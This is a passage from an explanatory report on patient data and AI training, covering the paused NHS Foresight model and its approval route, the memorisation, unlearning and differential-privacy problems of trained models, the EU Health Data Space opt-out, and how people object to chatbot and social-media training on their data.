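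The matches also don't show that the public caused the recommendations. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare gathered evidence from industry, clinicians and other groups too, and its June 2026 report describes "broad alignment" between them. If manufacturers and doctors also wanted oversight to continue after approval, the Commission might have recommended it without any workshops. Its deputy chair, Henrietta Hughes, gives patients some of the credit, though. In Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare*, she says patients want to know when AI is used and who is accountable. Published safety information meets only part of that wish, because a patient can read a device's safety record without learning whether anyone used the device on them.

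### Who asked about training data

The Commission's main subject was whether AI products are safe and effective. None of the main findings that Ipsos reports, the recommendations that the Royal College of Radiologists picks out, or the first steps in the government's response concerns whose records developers may train on. A device regulator may ask what data a developer used to judge whether a product works for patients of every background, and may be satisfied with the answer even if nobody consulted the patients whose data was used.

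In an earlier Health Foundation poll of more than 7,000 people, 75% supported sharing at least some of their health data to develop AI in the NHS, according to Digital Health's *Most people open to sharing health data to develop AI* (2024). Support was lower for any particular kind of data, such as eye health (59%) or medicines (58%). UKAuthority's *Most people support sharing health data for AI* reports that 39% of people in the lowest socioeconomic group would not share any health data for this purpose, compared with 16% in the highest.

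Under an opt-in, a gap like that could distort the training data. If the two groups were the same size and everyone acted on their answer, 84% of the highest group and 61% of the lowest would opt in, so the lowest group would supply 42% of the two groups' records instead of half. Automatic enrolment would probably keep the data more balanced, because far fewer people opt out than tell pollsters they object. England's opt-out rate is 5.6%. But a model would then learn from the records of many people who did not want to share them, and they would disproportionately be poorer patients.

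## Foresight, the AI model trained on 57 million NHS records

Researchers at University College London (UCL) and King's College London were already building Foresight from the records of almost everyone in England when the Health Foundation's poll on sharing data for AI came out in 2024. The model predicts what will happen to a patient next. The team announced it in May 2025. About a month later, NHS England paused the project after family doctors said they had not known that anyone was training AI on GP data collected for COVID-19 research.

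### How Foresight works

Foresight processes a medical history much as a chatbot processes a sentence. The team turned each coded entry in a record, such as a diagnosis, an operation or a prescription, into a token, the unit that a language model works with. The team's poster, *Foresight-SDE*, reports a vocabulary of about 40,000 tokens. During pretraining, the model learns to estimate how likely each token is to come next, given the earlier events in the record. NHS England compares the result to "an auto-complete function for medical timelines".

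These predictions multiply into a probability for a whole history, where the vertical bar means "given":

P(history) = P(event 1) × P(event 2 | event 1) × … × P(event n | all earlier events)

One way to forecast with such a model is to simulate a patient's future. Software picks the next event at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the history and repeats. If 80 out of 1,000 simulated futures for a man with diabetes include a heart attack within five years, his estimated risk is 8%.

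Foresight is a transformer, a type of model that can give weight to any earlier event in a patient's history, so an operation ten years ago may count for more than last week's prescription. Real World Data Science (2025) reports that transformers trained on patient histories have predicted future events with state-of-the-art accuracy. It also cites a Microsoft preprint that found their performance scales predictably, as it does for the models behind ChatGPT, which gives researchers a reason to want as many records as possible. *NHS England pauses AI project fed health data of 57m patients* (Ball, 2025) reports that Foresight used Llama 2, an open language model from Meta, and that Meta had no access to patient data.

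The team had tried an earlier version at two London hospital trusts, according to King's College London. For the national version, it worked inside NHS England's secure data environment, where it set up the first cluster of graphics processors with support from Amazon's cloud business and the software company Databricks. The training data included hospital admissions, vaccinations and GP records. It covered 57 million people according to NHS England, but 51 million patients and 13 billion events according to the poster. The team hoped to forecast demand for services, find high-risk patients, and estimate how people would have fared under a different treatment.

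### The approval route

The GP records came from a dataset that the NHS began collecting in 2020 for COVID-19 purposes only. Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), a research charity, obtained access to it through its British Heart Foundation Data Science Centre. The data sharing agreement covered a broad programme on how COVID-19 affected people with other health conditions, and how those conditions affected COVID-19. Researchers at the participating universities could propose individual projects within the programme.

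They did not have to take each proposal to NHS England. medConfidential's *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), a complaint addressed to regulators, quotes the centre's rules, under which an Approvals and Oversight Board could approve a project, approve it with conditions or reject it. The board took about a month on average. The announcement of Foresight mentioned a public contributor "involved in reviewing and approving this project". medConfidential says that more than 100 other projects also went through the board without review by NHS England's independent advisers.

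NHS England had told the public that projects would follow a different route, with review by an independent group, now the Advisory Group for Data. Projects using GP data were also supposed to go to the Profession Advisory Group, which includes members from the BMA and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP). medConfidential searched both groups' published minutes and found no review of Foresight.

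The minutes from May and June 2025 fit that account. *Advisory Group for Data (AGD)* (2025), which covers NHS England's meeting of the group on 15 May, lists Foresight under "any other business" as an update on a case study. An NHS England official told the group that the secure environment had already provided the records to train the model, and nobody asked the group whether the project should go ahead. The official called this use of data novel and said NHS England was still working on how to govern such projects.

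On 5 June the group heard that NHS England had paused Foresight. According to NHS England's minutes for that day, it had already told the research team not to start new projects under the umbrella agreement. A last batch of eight projects would come to the group for advice a week later.

According to NHS England's minutes for 12 June, the doctors' group considered the umbrella agreement in June 2020 and July 2021, and the Advisory Group for Data considered it in February 2024. medConfidential dates the start of Foresight to 2023, so the doctors had reviewed a research programme during an emergency, at least a year before anyone proposed training Foresight under it. This explains how NHS England could say, in Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern*, that the doctors' group had reviewed the agreement, while doctors' leaders said they knew nothing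 about the AI model.

### Whether Foresight was COVID-19 research

If the Advisory Group for Data had reviewed Foresight, it would have had to decide whether a general model of patients' futures counted as COVID-19 research. Its decisions on the last eight projects suggest how it might have approached the question.

The group supported four of the eight projects, so medConfidential's complaint is wrong to say that the majority failed. Its decisions depended on whether COVID-19 was central to the project. Most members rejected a simulation of aortic disease because it had added COVID-19 to a wider piece of work. They supported a study of stroke and dementia that included models for predicting patients' risk, but advised the researchers to concentrate on COVID-19. For all eight projects, the group complained that the paperwork did not make clear which datasets the researchers would use.

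Foresight had something in common with both projects. Its publicity promised early warning of heart attacks, hospital admissions and new diagnoses, which sounds like the wider kind of work, but the team later wrote that it had tested the model on "direct and indirect COVID-19 outcomes". The group might have rejected Foresight, approved a narrower version, or asked for changes to the data. At the June meeting, the group asked NHS England to check whether any of the eight projects would use AI, and to make sure it knew what any resulting models would be used for after the projects ended.

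### The pause and the regulator

Early reactions to Foresight were warm. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the development of a generative AI model*, the engineer Junade Ali called the combination of generative AI and health data exciting. Doctors objected through the Joint GP IT Committee, which the BMA and the RCGP run together. The committee asked NHS England to stop processing the data and refer itself to the Information Commissioner. In Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*, David Wrigley of the BMA said it was unclear whether NHS England had followed the correct processes. RCGP (2025) based its objection on GPs' duties as data controllers and said GPs wanted to be sure that nobody was using the data "beyond its scope". NHS England agreed to a pause while its data protection officer reviewed the project.

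Little of what followed is public. On 7 August 2025 an NHS England official updated the Advisory Group for Data in a confidential session, and NHS England's minutes do not include what the official said. The Information Commissioner's Office withheld part of its correspondence with NHS England about Foresight when someone requested it, according to its disclosure log (ICO's *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025)).

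The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) does not appear to have published a finding on Foresight. The available account comes from medConfidential, a critic of the project, in *The Adolescent Health Study*, which attacks a later study led by one of the people behind Foresight's approval. medConfidential reports that the ICO was investigating a complaint from the BMA, and that HDR UK told the ICO that NHS England had made all the decisions. By this account, the ICO accepted that NHS England, not HDR UK, was the data controller, and the complaint against HDR UK did not proceed. The ICO also accepted NHS England's word that Foresight was a COVID-19 project. Elsewhere in the same article, medConfidential says the ICO found that HDR UK had not followed NHS England's rules. Outsiders cannot tell how these conclusions fit together without the original findings.

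There are at least three accounts of who controlled the data. The June minutes name 16 universities as data controllers, including UCL and King's. According to medConfidential, the regulator named NHS England. medConfidential itself says it was HDR UK, citing an email address that the team's later paper gives for access requests. The address is weak evidence. The board's power to approve or reject projects is better evidence, because those are a data controller's decisions. As a result of the confusion, each organisation could refer a patient with a complaint to another.

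medConfidential quotes a preprint about the model that the researchers published in August 2026. By the time of the pause, they had trained several versions, including one on the full dataset, and had measured how well the predictions matched what happened to patients. They had not yet asked to export any results, so the preprint contains none, and no outsider can yet judge whether Foresight predicts anything better than existing methods. medConfidential argues that the publicity of May 2025 was therefore based either on nothing or on a breach of the rules. That goes too far, since researchers can see their own results inside the secure environment, and the announcement mostly described what the model could do one day.

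In 2026, a new government direction allowed wider reuse of the pandemic GP data, according to medConfidential. Foresight remained paused. The direction may make a similar project easier to approve, but it came three years after Foresight began.

### De-identified or personal

NHS England and the researchers defended the project mainly on privacy grounds. NIHR UCLH BRC, a research centre at UCL's partner hospitals, says in its announcement *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* that "personal information has been stripped away" from the data. The records and the model stayed in NHS England's secure environment, and results could leave only after a member of NHS staff had checked that no one could be identified from them.

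medConfidential replies that only the name, address, date of birth and NHS number had gone. The dates of her maternity care would still make almost any mother of three unique in the dataset, as in the Australian medical bills. The complaint also cites the regulator's guidance, which states that pseudonymised data is still personal data. On this point medConfidential seems to have won. In medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), it says that the government, HDR UK, the preprint's authors and the regulator now all agree with it.

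Both sides can be right about the facts because they were answering different objections. The secure environment limits who can see a record and what they can take away. The GPs had asked whether the project fell within the purpose for which they had handed over the records, and those limits do not affect that.

### Which opt-outs applied

The pandemic dataset left out the GP records of patients who had registered the GP-level opt-out. That opt-out alone would not have kept their hospital admissions out of the model.

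The national opt-out did not apply, because its rules exempt work on infectious disease. medConfidential accepts that this exemption was legitimate for pandemic research. In 2025, national opt-outs outnumbered GP-level ones by more than a million, so at least that many people had told the NHS not to use their records for research but still had their GP history in the dataset.

If Foresight was not really COVID-19 research, the exemption does not apply, but the records of people who had registered a national opt-out would probably have been included anyway. NHS England has treated coded records in its secure environment as anonymous, and the opt-out does not cover anonymous data. A ruling against the project would have helped these people by removing the team's permission to use anyone's pandemic GP records. The usual charge that the project "bypassed" opt-outs is therefore only partly fair.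 NHS England seems to have followed its opt-out rules, but those rules gave most objectors no protection.

### What a trained model may remember

Before a researcher takes a table of heart attack counts by age group out of the secure environment, a member of staff can read every cell and delete any that describe only two or three people. A trained model, however, is several gigabytes of numbers. No single number corresponds to a patient, and nobody can read through them to find out what patient information the model contains.

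Training rewards accurate predictions, however the model makes them. The model does best by learning patterns that thousands of patients share, but it can predict a very unusual history better by storing part of it, which researchers call memorisation. Security researchers have recovered word-for-word passages of training text from language models just by prompting them.

Consider again the mother whose friends know her three children's birthdays. Someone with access to the model could enter the three births as the start of a history and ask what comes next. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model gives a 60% chance of a psychiatric admission. It may have memorised her record, or it may have worked out from the pattern of births that such an admission is common. The way to tell is to compare two models:

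memorisation = P(admission | births), trained with her record − P(admission | births), trained without it

If the second model gives 1%, her own record accounts for 59 of the 60 percentage points. If it gives 58%, the model has mostly learned a pattern among women in general, and would give about the same probability for a mother whose record was never in the data. This example assumes that the model receives dates precise enough to single her out, which depends on how the team encoded them.

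Training a second model for each of 57 million people is not feasible, so auditors compare patients who were in the training data with similar patients whom the researchers held back. If the model predicts the first group's records with noticeably more confidence, it has memorised some of the training data. *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs* (2026) calls for audits of software that learns from real health records to produce artificial ones. Foresight can do much the same thing by generating artificial patient histories. In its complaint, medConfidential said the project had not assessed how it would prove that the model contained no personal data.

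While the model stays inside the secure environment, memorisation adds little danger, since the few researchers who can query it can already see the coded records. To use it, a hospital would need either a copy of the model, which might take patients' details with it, or a live connection to the environment. With a connection, every prediction would be an output that needed checking, and staff could not check thousands a day by hand. The preprint anticipates "real-time model deployment". medConfidential wants researchers to test models inside the environment and release only what they learn, such as which treatment works better for which patients. That would be safer, but it would rule out most of the uses on the team's poster, which depend on running the model on new patients.

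### Removing one person from a trained model

Deleting a patient's record after training does not change the model. Developers can deal with this in a few ways, but each has a serious drawback.

- They can retrain the model without the person's record, but they could not keep up with objections. In the summer of 2026 people were registering national opt-outs at a rate of roughly 500 a day.
- They can split the records into, say, 100 groups, train a small model on each and combine the predictions. An objection then requires them to retrain only one small model. But a model that learns from half a million patients will miss things that one trained on 57 million would find.
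- They can adjust the finished model to weaken the person's influence, which is called machine unlearning. It is much cheaper, but it is hard to show that the information has really gone.
- They can limit each person's influence during training, so that there is little to remove later.

The last of these has a precise form, called differential privacy. Take any two sets of records that differ by one patient. For any result that training could produce, the method guarantees that:

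P(result with the patient) ≤ e^ε × P(result without the patient) + δ

Here ε and δ are small numbers that the developer chooses, and smaller values give more protection. If ε is 0.1 and δ is close to zero, including a woman's record can raise the chance of any result by a factor of at most about 1.105, for example from 1% to 1.1%. Developers do this by limiting how far one patient's record can shift the model at each training step, then adding random noise. The noise obscures rare patterns first. This would be a serious drawback for Foresight, because one of the main reasons to train on a whole population is to learn about patients with rare conditions.

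A health service could also set a deadline for objections before each training run, and retrain every year or two without the records of people who had objected since the last run. Those people would have to wait, but they would know when their objection would take effect. Few patients could have met such a deadline for Foresight because few knew about the project. NHS England could still delete the whole model, which would remove everyone's records from it at once.

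### What approval by lay members was worth

The public contributors on HDR UK's board had a part in the actual decision, unlike the members of most citizens' juries. A jury's recommendations can go unanswered for years, but the board could have stopped Foresight from starting by rejecting it. The contributors may also have done their job well. Lay members can ask whether a project is worth doing, whether its summary makes sense and who stands to gain, and a model that might prevent heart attacks does well on all three questions.

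The board's members were in a poor position to judge whether a promise about COVID-19 covered a general model. The promise had been made to GPs and patients, and the board belonged to the organisation that had brought the researchers together and later publicised their work. medConfidential could not find out what the members had been told. A few contributors also could not represent 57 million people who had no chance to disagree with them. HDR UK listed approved projects on its centre's website, with plain English summaries. But NHS England's public register had only an entry for the umbrella agreement, so a patient who looked there would not have found Foresight.

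The first version of the model had better governance for some of its data. *Foresight* (2022) describes the research database at South London and Maudsley, a mental health trust. Patients there helped to develop the database and manage its governance, a committee decides on access, and any patient can opt out even though the records are de-identified. The national project kept lay involvement in approvals, but patients who had registered only the national opt-out had no equivalent right to refuse.

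A committee of GPs with no formal role in the approval process stopped the project by asking NHS England to halt it. NHS England could have refused, but GP practices are the data controllers for their patients' records, and it needs their cooperation for every future collection. If Parliament passes the Health Bill as proposed and control of those records moves to ministers, a committee like this one will have much less bargaining power.

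## The European Health Data Space and its legal opt-out

Patients in England could not easily have found out who had approved Foresight. From March 2029, a developer who wants to train a similar model on records from an EU country will be able to apply to a public authority, which must publish its decision. Patients in every member state will also have a right to opt out from then. Both rules come from Regulation (EU) 2025/327, which sets up the European Health Data Space. The regulation also covers sharing records across borders for patients' own care. Its rules on secondary use, such as model training, are in chapter IV of the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's online database of law.

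### The data and the applicants

Organisations that hold health data, including public hospitals, private clinics, research institutes and makers of wellness apps, will have to provide it for approved secondary uses. Individuals, such as doctors who work alone, and very small businesses are exempt unless national law includes them. The data includes electronic health records, reimbursement claims, disease registries, readings from medical devices, and genomes. It also includes information about people's behaviour, environment and economic circumstances that bears on their health.

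Any person or organisation, including a company, can apply for data, but only public bodies can get it for public health work, policymaking or official statistics. Applicants from outside the EU can apply only if their own country offers Europeans similar access. An American company could apparently avoid that condition by applying through a European subsidiary.

### From application to permit

Each country must name at least one health data access body, a public authority that decides on applications, gathers the data and supervises its use. Suppose the university team and the software company from the earlier example wanted ten years of birth records from Ireland.

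1. They describe their purpose, the data they want, the expected benefit, their safeguards and everyone who will have access. If they want individual coded records, they have to explain why anonymous data would not be enough.
2. The access body publishes the application and checks it against a list of legal criteria. It has three months, or six in complex cases.
3. If it grants a permit, hospitals normally have three months to supply the records. The access body then has two months to make them available in a secure data environment.
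4. The team works there and can take out only non-personal data. It has to publish its results within 18 months of finishing.
5. The permit lasts for up to ten years, and the access body can extend it once for up to ten more. The records have to be gone from the secure environment within six months of the permit's expiry.

An applicant who only needs totals can ask the access body to calculate them, and never sees the records.

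The access body has to publish every permit and refusal within 30 working days, with its reasons. If a user breaks the rules, the body can revoke the permit and bar the user for up to five years. It can also impose fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover for trying to re-identify people. NHS England's advisory groups have none of these powers.

The access body has less freedom than an advisory group in one respect, though, because it must grant a permit if the application meets the legal criteria. It could turn down the birth project for requesting more data than it needs, but not because most people in Ireland dislike the company. National ethics rules may add grounds for refusal, but they generally cannot require patients' consent.

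### AI training and forbidden uses

Article 53 permits health data to be reused for scientific research, which includes "training, testing and evaluation of algorithms", including AI systems. AI developers therefore apply on the same terms as epidemiologists. Their research must concern health or care and aim to benefit people such as patients and health professionals. A tool for diagnosing sepsis would easily meet these conditions. A company that wanted hospital records to improve a general-purpose chatbot would have a weaker case, though it could point out that people ask chatbots for medical advice. Access bodies will have to decide which projects qualify.

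Foresight might well have qualified for access under the regulation. Family doctors objected that the NHS had collected the GP data for COVID-19 purposes only, but the regulation allows reuse for other purposes, so an access body would not normally have to consider that objection. It would have to consider whether the team needed the records of 57 million people.

Article 54 forbids using the data to make decisions that harm people, such as refusing them insurance or raising their premiums. It also forbids advertising and the development of harmful products such as tobacco and weapons. The ban covers decisions about groups as well as individuals, so it seems to rule out the kind of insurance pricing that caused outrage over care.data. However, it may not apply to later uses of a model trained on the data. For example, a developer could train a model for hospitals and later license it to an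 insurer, which would run it on its own customers' details without ever handling data obtained under the permit.

### One opt-out, step by step

Suppose the access body issues the permit for the birth records in June 2029, and one of the mothers opts out that September. She does not have to give a reason and can reverse her decision at any time. Ireland decides whether she does this online, on paper or both, and whether she can refuse some uses while allowing others. In *D8.1 Guideline for Health Data Access Bodies on implementing opt-out*, Misek, Bencze and colleagues (2026) give the new authorities non-binding advice on how far an opt-out extends. For this mother, the position would be as follows:

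| Use of her data | Does the opt-out stop it? |
|---|---|
| The birth project, under the June permit | No |
| A project that applied in July and gets its permit in November | Yes, unless an override applies |
| Data that someone anonymised before she opted out | No |
| A cancer registry that operates under a separate national law | No, unless that law adopts the opt-out |
| Records of an operation she had in Belgium | No, she would have to opt out there too |
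| Her own medical care | No, this needs a separate opt-out, which countries may choose to offer |

With an extension, the June permit could let the birth project use her record until 2049, and nothing in Article 71 makes an extension count as a new permit. Her record's influence remains in any model the team trained before September. The team could also train a new version on her record years later if the permit still allowed it. A rival team that got its permit after September would have to leave her record out.

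A finished model can leave the secure environment only if it contains no personal data, and the access body must check this before the download. Chapter IV has no specific test for models. If the access body classes the model as anonymous, the team can download it, and later opt-outs will not affect it. If the access body finds that the model has memorised patients' details, it must keep the model inside and presumably delete it after the permit expires. The Commission must issue technical rules for secure environments by March 2027, and could settle the question in those rules.

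If the mother suspects that someone has ignored her opt-out, she can complain to the data protection authority, which can impose fines. But she may never hear directly that a project has used her record. The access body publishes a list of who has used which datasets, and she would have to work out whether she was likely to be in one. If researchers discover something significant about her health, the hospital must tell her or her doctor, subject to national rules, unless she has asked not to know.

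### When a country can override an opt-out

A country may pass a law that makes the records of people who have opted out available again. Only public health bodies and organisations working for public authorities can use such a law. They must need the data for public health, policymaking, official statistics or "scientific research for important reasons of public interest", and have no other way to get it in time. The regulation's introductory text gives rare diseases and emerging health threats as examples.

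A company could not use an override to develop a product on its own behalf. But since AI training counts as scientific research, a health ministry might be able to commission a company to train a rare-disease model on the records of people who had opted out. The permit would have to state that an override applied and why, and the access body would have to publish it.

### Dates and pending changes

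The regulation has been in force since March 2025, but most of it does not apply yet.

- **26 March 2027:** the general rules start to apply, and countries must have named their access bodies.
- **26 March 2029:** secondary use and the right to opt out begin, for most types of data.
- **26 March 2031:** genetic and other molecular data, clinical trials, research cohorts, and data on social and environmental influences on health are added.
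- **26 March 2033:** the Commission's first evaluation is due, including the effects of the opt-out on research and fundamental rights.
- **26 March 2035:** countries outside the EU can join the cross-border network, and a wider evaluation is due.

Opt-outs do not affect earlier permits, so the date each country opens its register matters. If a country waited until March 2029, people might have only weeks to opt out before the first permits.

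In 2026 officials were mostly working out the details. In April the EU published rules for a board of national representatives to coordinate the system, according to Europalov's *Det europeiske helsedataområdet* (2026). In June a draft guideline on telling people how others use their data was open for consultation, according to TMF's *EHDS* (2026). In September, Europalov reports, the Commission sought comments on draft technical rules for HealthData@EU, the network that will handle cross-border requests.

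A proposed change to general data protection law could affect patients more. The Commission's Digital Omnibus of November 2025 would amend several digital laws, including the General Data Protection Regulation (Arnold & Porter, *EU Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The Standing Committee of European Doctors, CPME (2026), advised against any change to the definitions of personal data and scientific research that would harm the health data space. The opt-out covers only personal data. If a new definition excluded coded records held by researchers who cannot trace them to individuals, people could opt out and still have their records used, as already happens in England. The changes were still proposals in October 2026, according to the software vendor IntuitionLabs' *EU Digital Omnibus* (2026).

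### The argument over opting in and opting out

The Commission's original proposal gave patients no right to opt out. *The European Health Data Space* (2026), a study by researchers in Ghent and Amsterdam, attributes this to concerns about the cost of relying on consent. Critics answered that the Commission had ignored alternatives such as broad consent, where a person agrees once to a range of future research, and dynamic consent, where people can make more specific choices and change them over time, usually online. Some critics wanted an opt-in, especially for genetic data and for sexual and reproductive health data.

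Others thought even an opt-out went too far. Health and drug industry groups warned of "scientific damage", according to Citeline's *EU Health Data Access Proposal Should Not Include Opt-Out Model, Pharma Says*. Estonia told the other governments in January 2025 that a general opt-out would not make data more secure and could make datasets less complete. Finland and Denmark, which both voted against the regulation, expected the opt-out to be technically complicated.

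The negotiators compromised on an opt-out that countries can override. Countries may also set stricter rules, possibly including an opt-in, for genetic and other molecular data, wellness apps, and biobanks, which store human samples. The regulation does not let them require consent for other records. The critics therefore won a possible opt-in for genetic data but largely lost on reproductive health, since a country could require consent for data from a period-tracking app but not for a medical record of an abortion.

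Estonia was right that an opt-out does little for security, but the citizens' juries also cared about who used the data and why, which better security does not address. At England's opt-out rate, missing data would mainly harm studies of small groups. A general opt-in would probably exclude far more data, as in Nijmegen, mainly because many people never answer. That is a good reason to prefer an opt-out, provided people know it exists.

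### What 27 experts expected

For the same study, the researchers interviewed 27 experts from 23 European countries between March and August 2024. Twelve worked at national health institutes and six at health data agencies. Many welcomed the opt-out as a way to respect people's rights, but they disagreed about how widely to publicise it. Some wanted every citizen to get a letter, while one thought the opt-out should be accessible but "not too much in your face". Many feared that misinformation would lead to mass opt-outs. In Finland, media coverage in 2024 had already led people to file so many objections with Findata, the national permit authority, that its services were delayed.

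Some experts wanted citizens to help settle disputed questions, such as when to override an opt-out. Others said their countries had little tradition of involving the public, or worried that patient organisations would favour their own diseases. Some also worried that companies would gain more than the public. Access bodies can charge only enough to cover costs, so health services cannot profit from access fees. The researchers suggest that countries could instead negotiate discounts on treatments and devices developed with the data.

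The researchers acknowledge that they interviewed no citizens. Many of the experts also worked for the kinds of organisation that may run the system or use the data, which gives them a reason to want few opt-outs. Their answers are a better guide to how officials may handle the opt-out than to what patients want.

### Where lay people could have a say

*The European Health Data Space* describes the regulation as requiring citizens' participation in several governing bodies, but the provisions it cites require less. Access bodies have to cooperate with patients' representatives, but need not give them a seat. The European board has to consult them on guidelines about significant health findings. The group that runs the cross-border network may invite them as observers. Patient organisations will also have places in a stakeholder forum, alongside industry, doctors and researchers, but the forum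 has no power over permits.

| Decision | Who decides | How lay people could take part |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to grant a permit | The access body | As members of an ethics committee or of the access body itself |
| Whether to allow overrides, and when | National lawmakers | Through a citizens' jury before they pass the law |
| Stricter rules for genetic and other sensitive data | National lawmakers | Through a citizens' jury |
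| How people learn about the opt-out and use it | National authorities | By helping to design and test it |
| How to coordinate the system across the EU | A board with two representatives per country | Through the stakeholder forum |
| How to run the cross-border network | One representative per country | As observers without a vote |

A country could appoint lay members to its access body, although the regulation's introductory text calls for members with suitable qualifications, experience and skills. Lay members could question whether a project would benefit patients or needed so much data. They could not reject an application that met the criteria, so the public could have more influence than lay members would have while lawmakers are still deciding on overrides and stricter national rules.

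Irish jurors have accepted automatic enrolment for AI training, and the regulation will introduce a similar system in 2029. It will also provide an authority that can stop misuse of the data, which is part of what the jurors wanted from a regulator. The jurors have not had a chance to say whether the state should be able to override an opt-out.

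## Objecting to the use of personal data by AI developers

A woman with epilepsy may have described her seizures to a neurologist, on a patient forum and to a chatbot. From 2029, a company that wants to train a model on the neurologist's notes in an EU country will have to apply to a public authority. No authority has to approve training on the forum post or the chat. The developer of a general-purpose model decides for itself whether to use them, and the woman has to find the right setting or write to object. Her options depend on how the developer got her words:

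| Source of the data | Who is told | When to refuse | Effect on models already trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a chatbot | Account holders, in the app or through new terms | Before the next training run | None |
| Public posts on a social network | Account holders, in the app or by email | Before the first training run, for full effect | None |
| Pages scraped from the web | Nobody individually, though developers publish general notices | Before the developer assembles its next dataset | Usually none, though the developer may block some answers |

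### Settings for chatbot conversations

In August 2025 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, began asking people on its free and paid consumer plans whether it could train on their conversations. According to Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), users can change this setting at any time, and the company keeps participants' data for five years. New users chose when they signed up, while existing users saw a notice with the switch already on and had to choose by early October to keep using Claude. Anthropic described this as opting in, but it worked as an opt-out for anyone who pressed "Accept" without noticing the switch. Turning the setting off later keeps a user's chats out of future training but does not change models already trained on them.

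In 2025, OpenAI and Google both let consumers opt out of having their chatbot conversations used for training. ChatGPT users could turn off a switch labelled "Improve the model for everyone". Gemini users could turn off the storage of their activity, which also kept later chats out of training. However, Google could keep conversations that human reviewers had already seen for up to three years, even if the user deleted them. ChatGPT users who had opted out could also accidentally undo that choice for a conversation, because rating one answer allowed OpenAI to use the whole conversation.

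Businesses get better terms than individuals. Anthropic's change did not apply to its services for companies, governments and schools, or to software developers who pay to build on its models. A law firm's chats therefore stay out of training without anyone having to find a setting, while a person who asks Claude about a divorce at home has to choose whether to allow training. Companies would probably refuse to buy a service that trained on their clients' secrets, but an individual customer doesn't have that bargaining power.

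The settings also give the choice to the user, even when the conversation is about someone else. If a man asks a chatbot how to support his sister after a miscarriage, he decides whether the developer can train on the conversation, and she may never learn that it took place.

### Meta's plan for European users

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, first told European users in May 2024 that it would train AI models on their public posts. The privacy group noyb complained to regulators in 11 countries. In June Meta paused the plan at the request of Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises the company for the whole EU because its European headquarters are in Dublin.

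Meta tried again on 14 April 2025, announcing that it would train its AI on adults' public posts and comments and on people's conversations with its chatbot, but not on private messages. Users got a notice in the app or by email with a link to an objection form. Training would begin on 27 May, so they had about six weeks to object, as long as patients in England had under the 2021 GP data plan. They could still object after that date, but only to future training.

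Meta's objection form covered only a user's own posts. If a friend who had not objected posted a photograph of the user with a caption about her illness, Meta could still use it. People without an account could appear in the data in the same way, and they got no notice.

On 21 May the Data Protection Commission said that Meta had improved its plan in response to the regulator's recommendations. The company had given users clearer notices, more time and an easier form. It had also added measures to remove identifying details from the data and to filter the models' output. The regulator did not block the training, but asked Meta to report in October on how well the safeguards were working. The Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), an account of its supervision of AI from 2021 to 2025, treats the right to object as a separate topic.

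A German consumer organisation asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne to stop Meta's training. The court refused on 23 May. It accepted that Meta had a legitimate aim and could not achieve it as effectively by less intrusive means. It also considered that the posts were already public and that users could object or make them private. Hamburg's data protection regulator then dropped its own urgent case against Meta. In August a court in Schleswig-Holstein turned down a similar request from a Dutch foundation because it found that the matter was not urgent. Both courts ruled in fast-track proceedings, so they did not finally settle whether the training was lawful.

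The Cologne court's reasoning relies on the objection form, which protects only people who know about it. Meta does not appear to have published how many people saw the notice or how many objected. The NHS publishes its opt-out figures, so outsiders could see that the 2021 plan had led to mass opt-outs. Without similar figures from Meta, outsiders cannot tell whether most of its users accepted the plan or missed the notice.

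### Requests about pages scraped from the web

Most pretraining data comes from websites, where the developer has no account holder to notify. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, consulted on this problem in 2024 and received more than 200 responses. Almond, then the ICO's executive director of regulatory risk, reported in *Generative AI developers, it's time to tell people how you're using their* (2024) that the ICO had found "a serious lack of transparency" about training data, which was damaging public trust.

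The ICO also refined its position on the legal grounds for scraping. An organisation that uses personal data needs one of a handful of grounds set out in law, such as consent. The ICO concluded that developers who scrape the web could realistically rely only on "legitimate interests", which requires them to pass three tests:

1. They must have a legitimate purpose, such as building a useful product.
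2. They must need the data for it. If they could get suitable text from publishers who had told their readers about the training, scraping becomes harder to justify.
3. Their purpose must not be outweighed by the interests and rights of the people in the data. This test is hard to pass when those people have no idea what is happening.

An organisation that relies on this legal basis does not have to ask people's permission, but they gain the right to object to the use of their data. The organisation can refuse an objection only on compelling grounds. Campaigners used the same right against the Federated Data Platform.

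Suppose the woman with epilepsy wants her forum posts left out of training data. She wrote them in 2015 under a nickname and does not know which developers have copied the forum, so she has to write to every one she can think of. A developer may answer that it cannot tell which of its billions of pages are hers. Data protection law relieves organisations of some duties in that situation, and several respondents to the ICO's consultation hoped this would apply to scraped data in general. Slaughter and May's *ICO gen AI consultation response* explains that the ICO disagreed. Developers have to consider each case separately, tell the person if they cannot identify her data, and give her an easy way to supply more information, such as her nickname and links to the posts.

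That is fairer than a flat refusal, but she has to reveal to an AI company that the nickname is hers. The company could then remove those pages from its next dataset, though it might miss copies on other sites or other members' replies that quote her.

Some developers also accept requests about a model's output. On its form, OpenAI asks people for examples of prompts that make ChatGPT produce information about them. The company may then block the answer, which may be what the person most wants. The information may still remain in the model, because removing it is hard for the same reasons that it is hard to remove one patient's data from Foresight.

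### The regulator's report of October 2026

In 2025 the ICO set up a programme to supervise the companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and other AI products. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) reports that the ICO chose 11 companies based on their share of the UK market, the risk that they would break the rules, and their use of higher-risk training data. The ICO paused its work with one of them, Elon Musk's xAI, after opening a formal investigation into the company's Grok chatbot.

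The ICO published its findings on 8 October 2026 in *Building trust and transparency into generative AI development*. The other ten companies had all changed their practices or promised to: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. DIGIT's *ICO Secures Better Data Protection from AI Developers* (2026) describes three kinds of change:

- clearer information about how the companies use personal data
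- stronger ways for people to exercise their rights, which include the right to object
- tougher assessments of the companies' own safeguards

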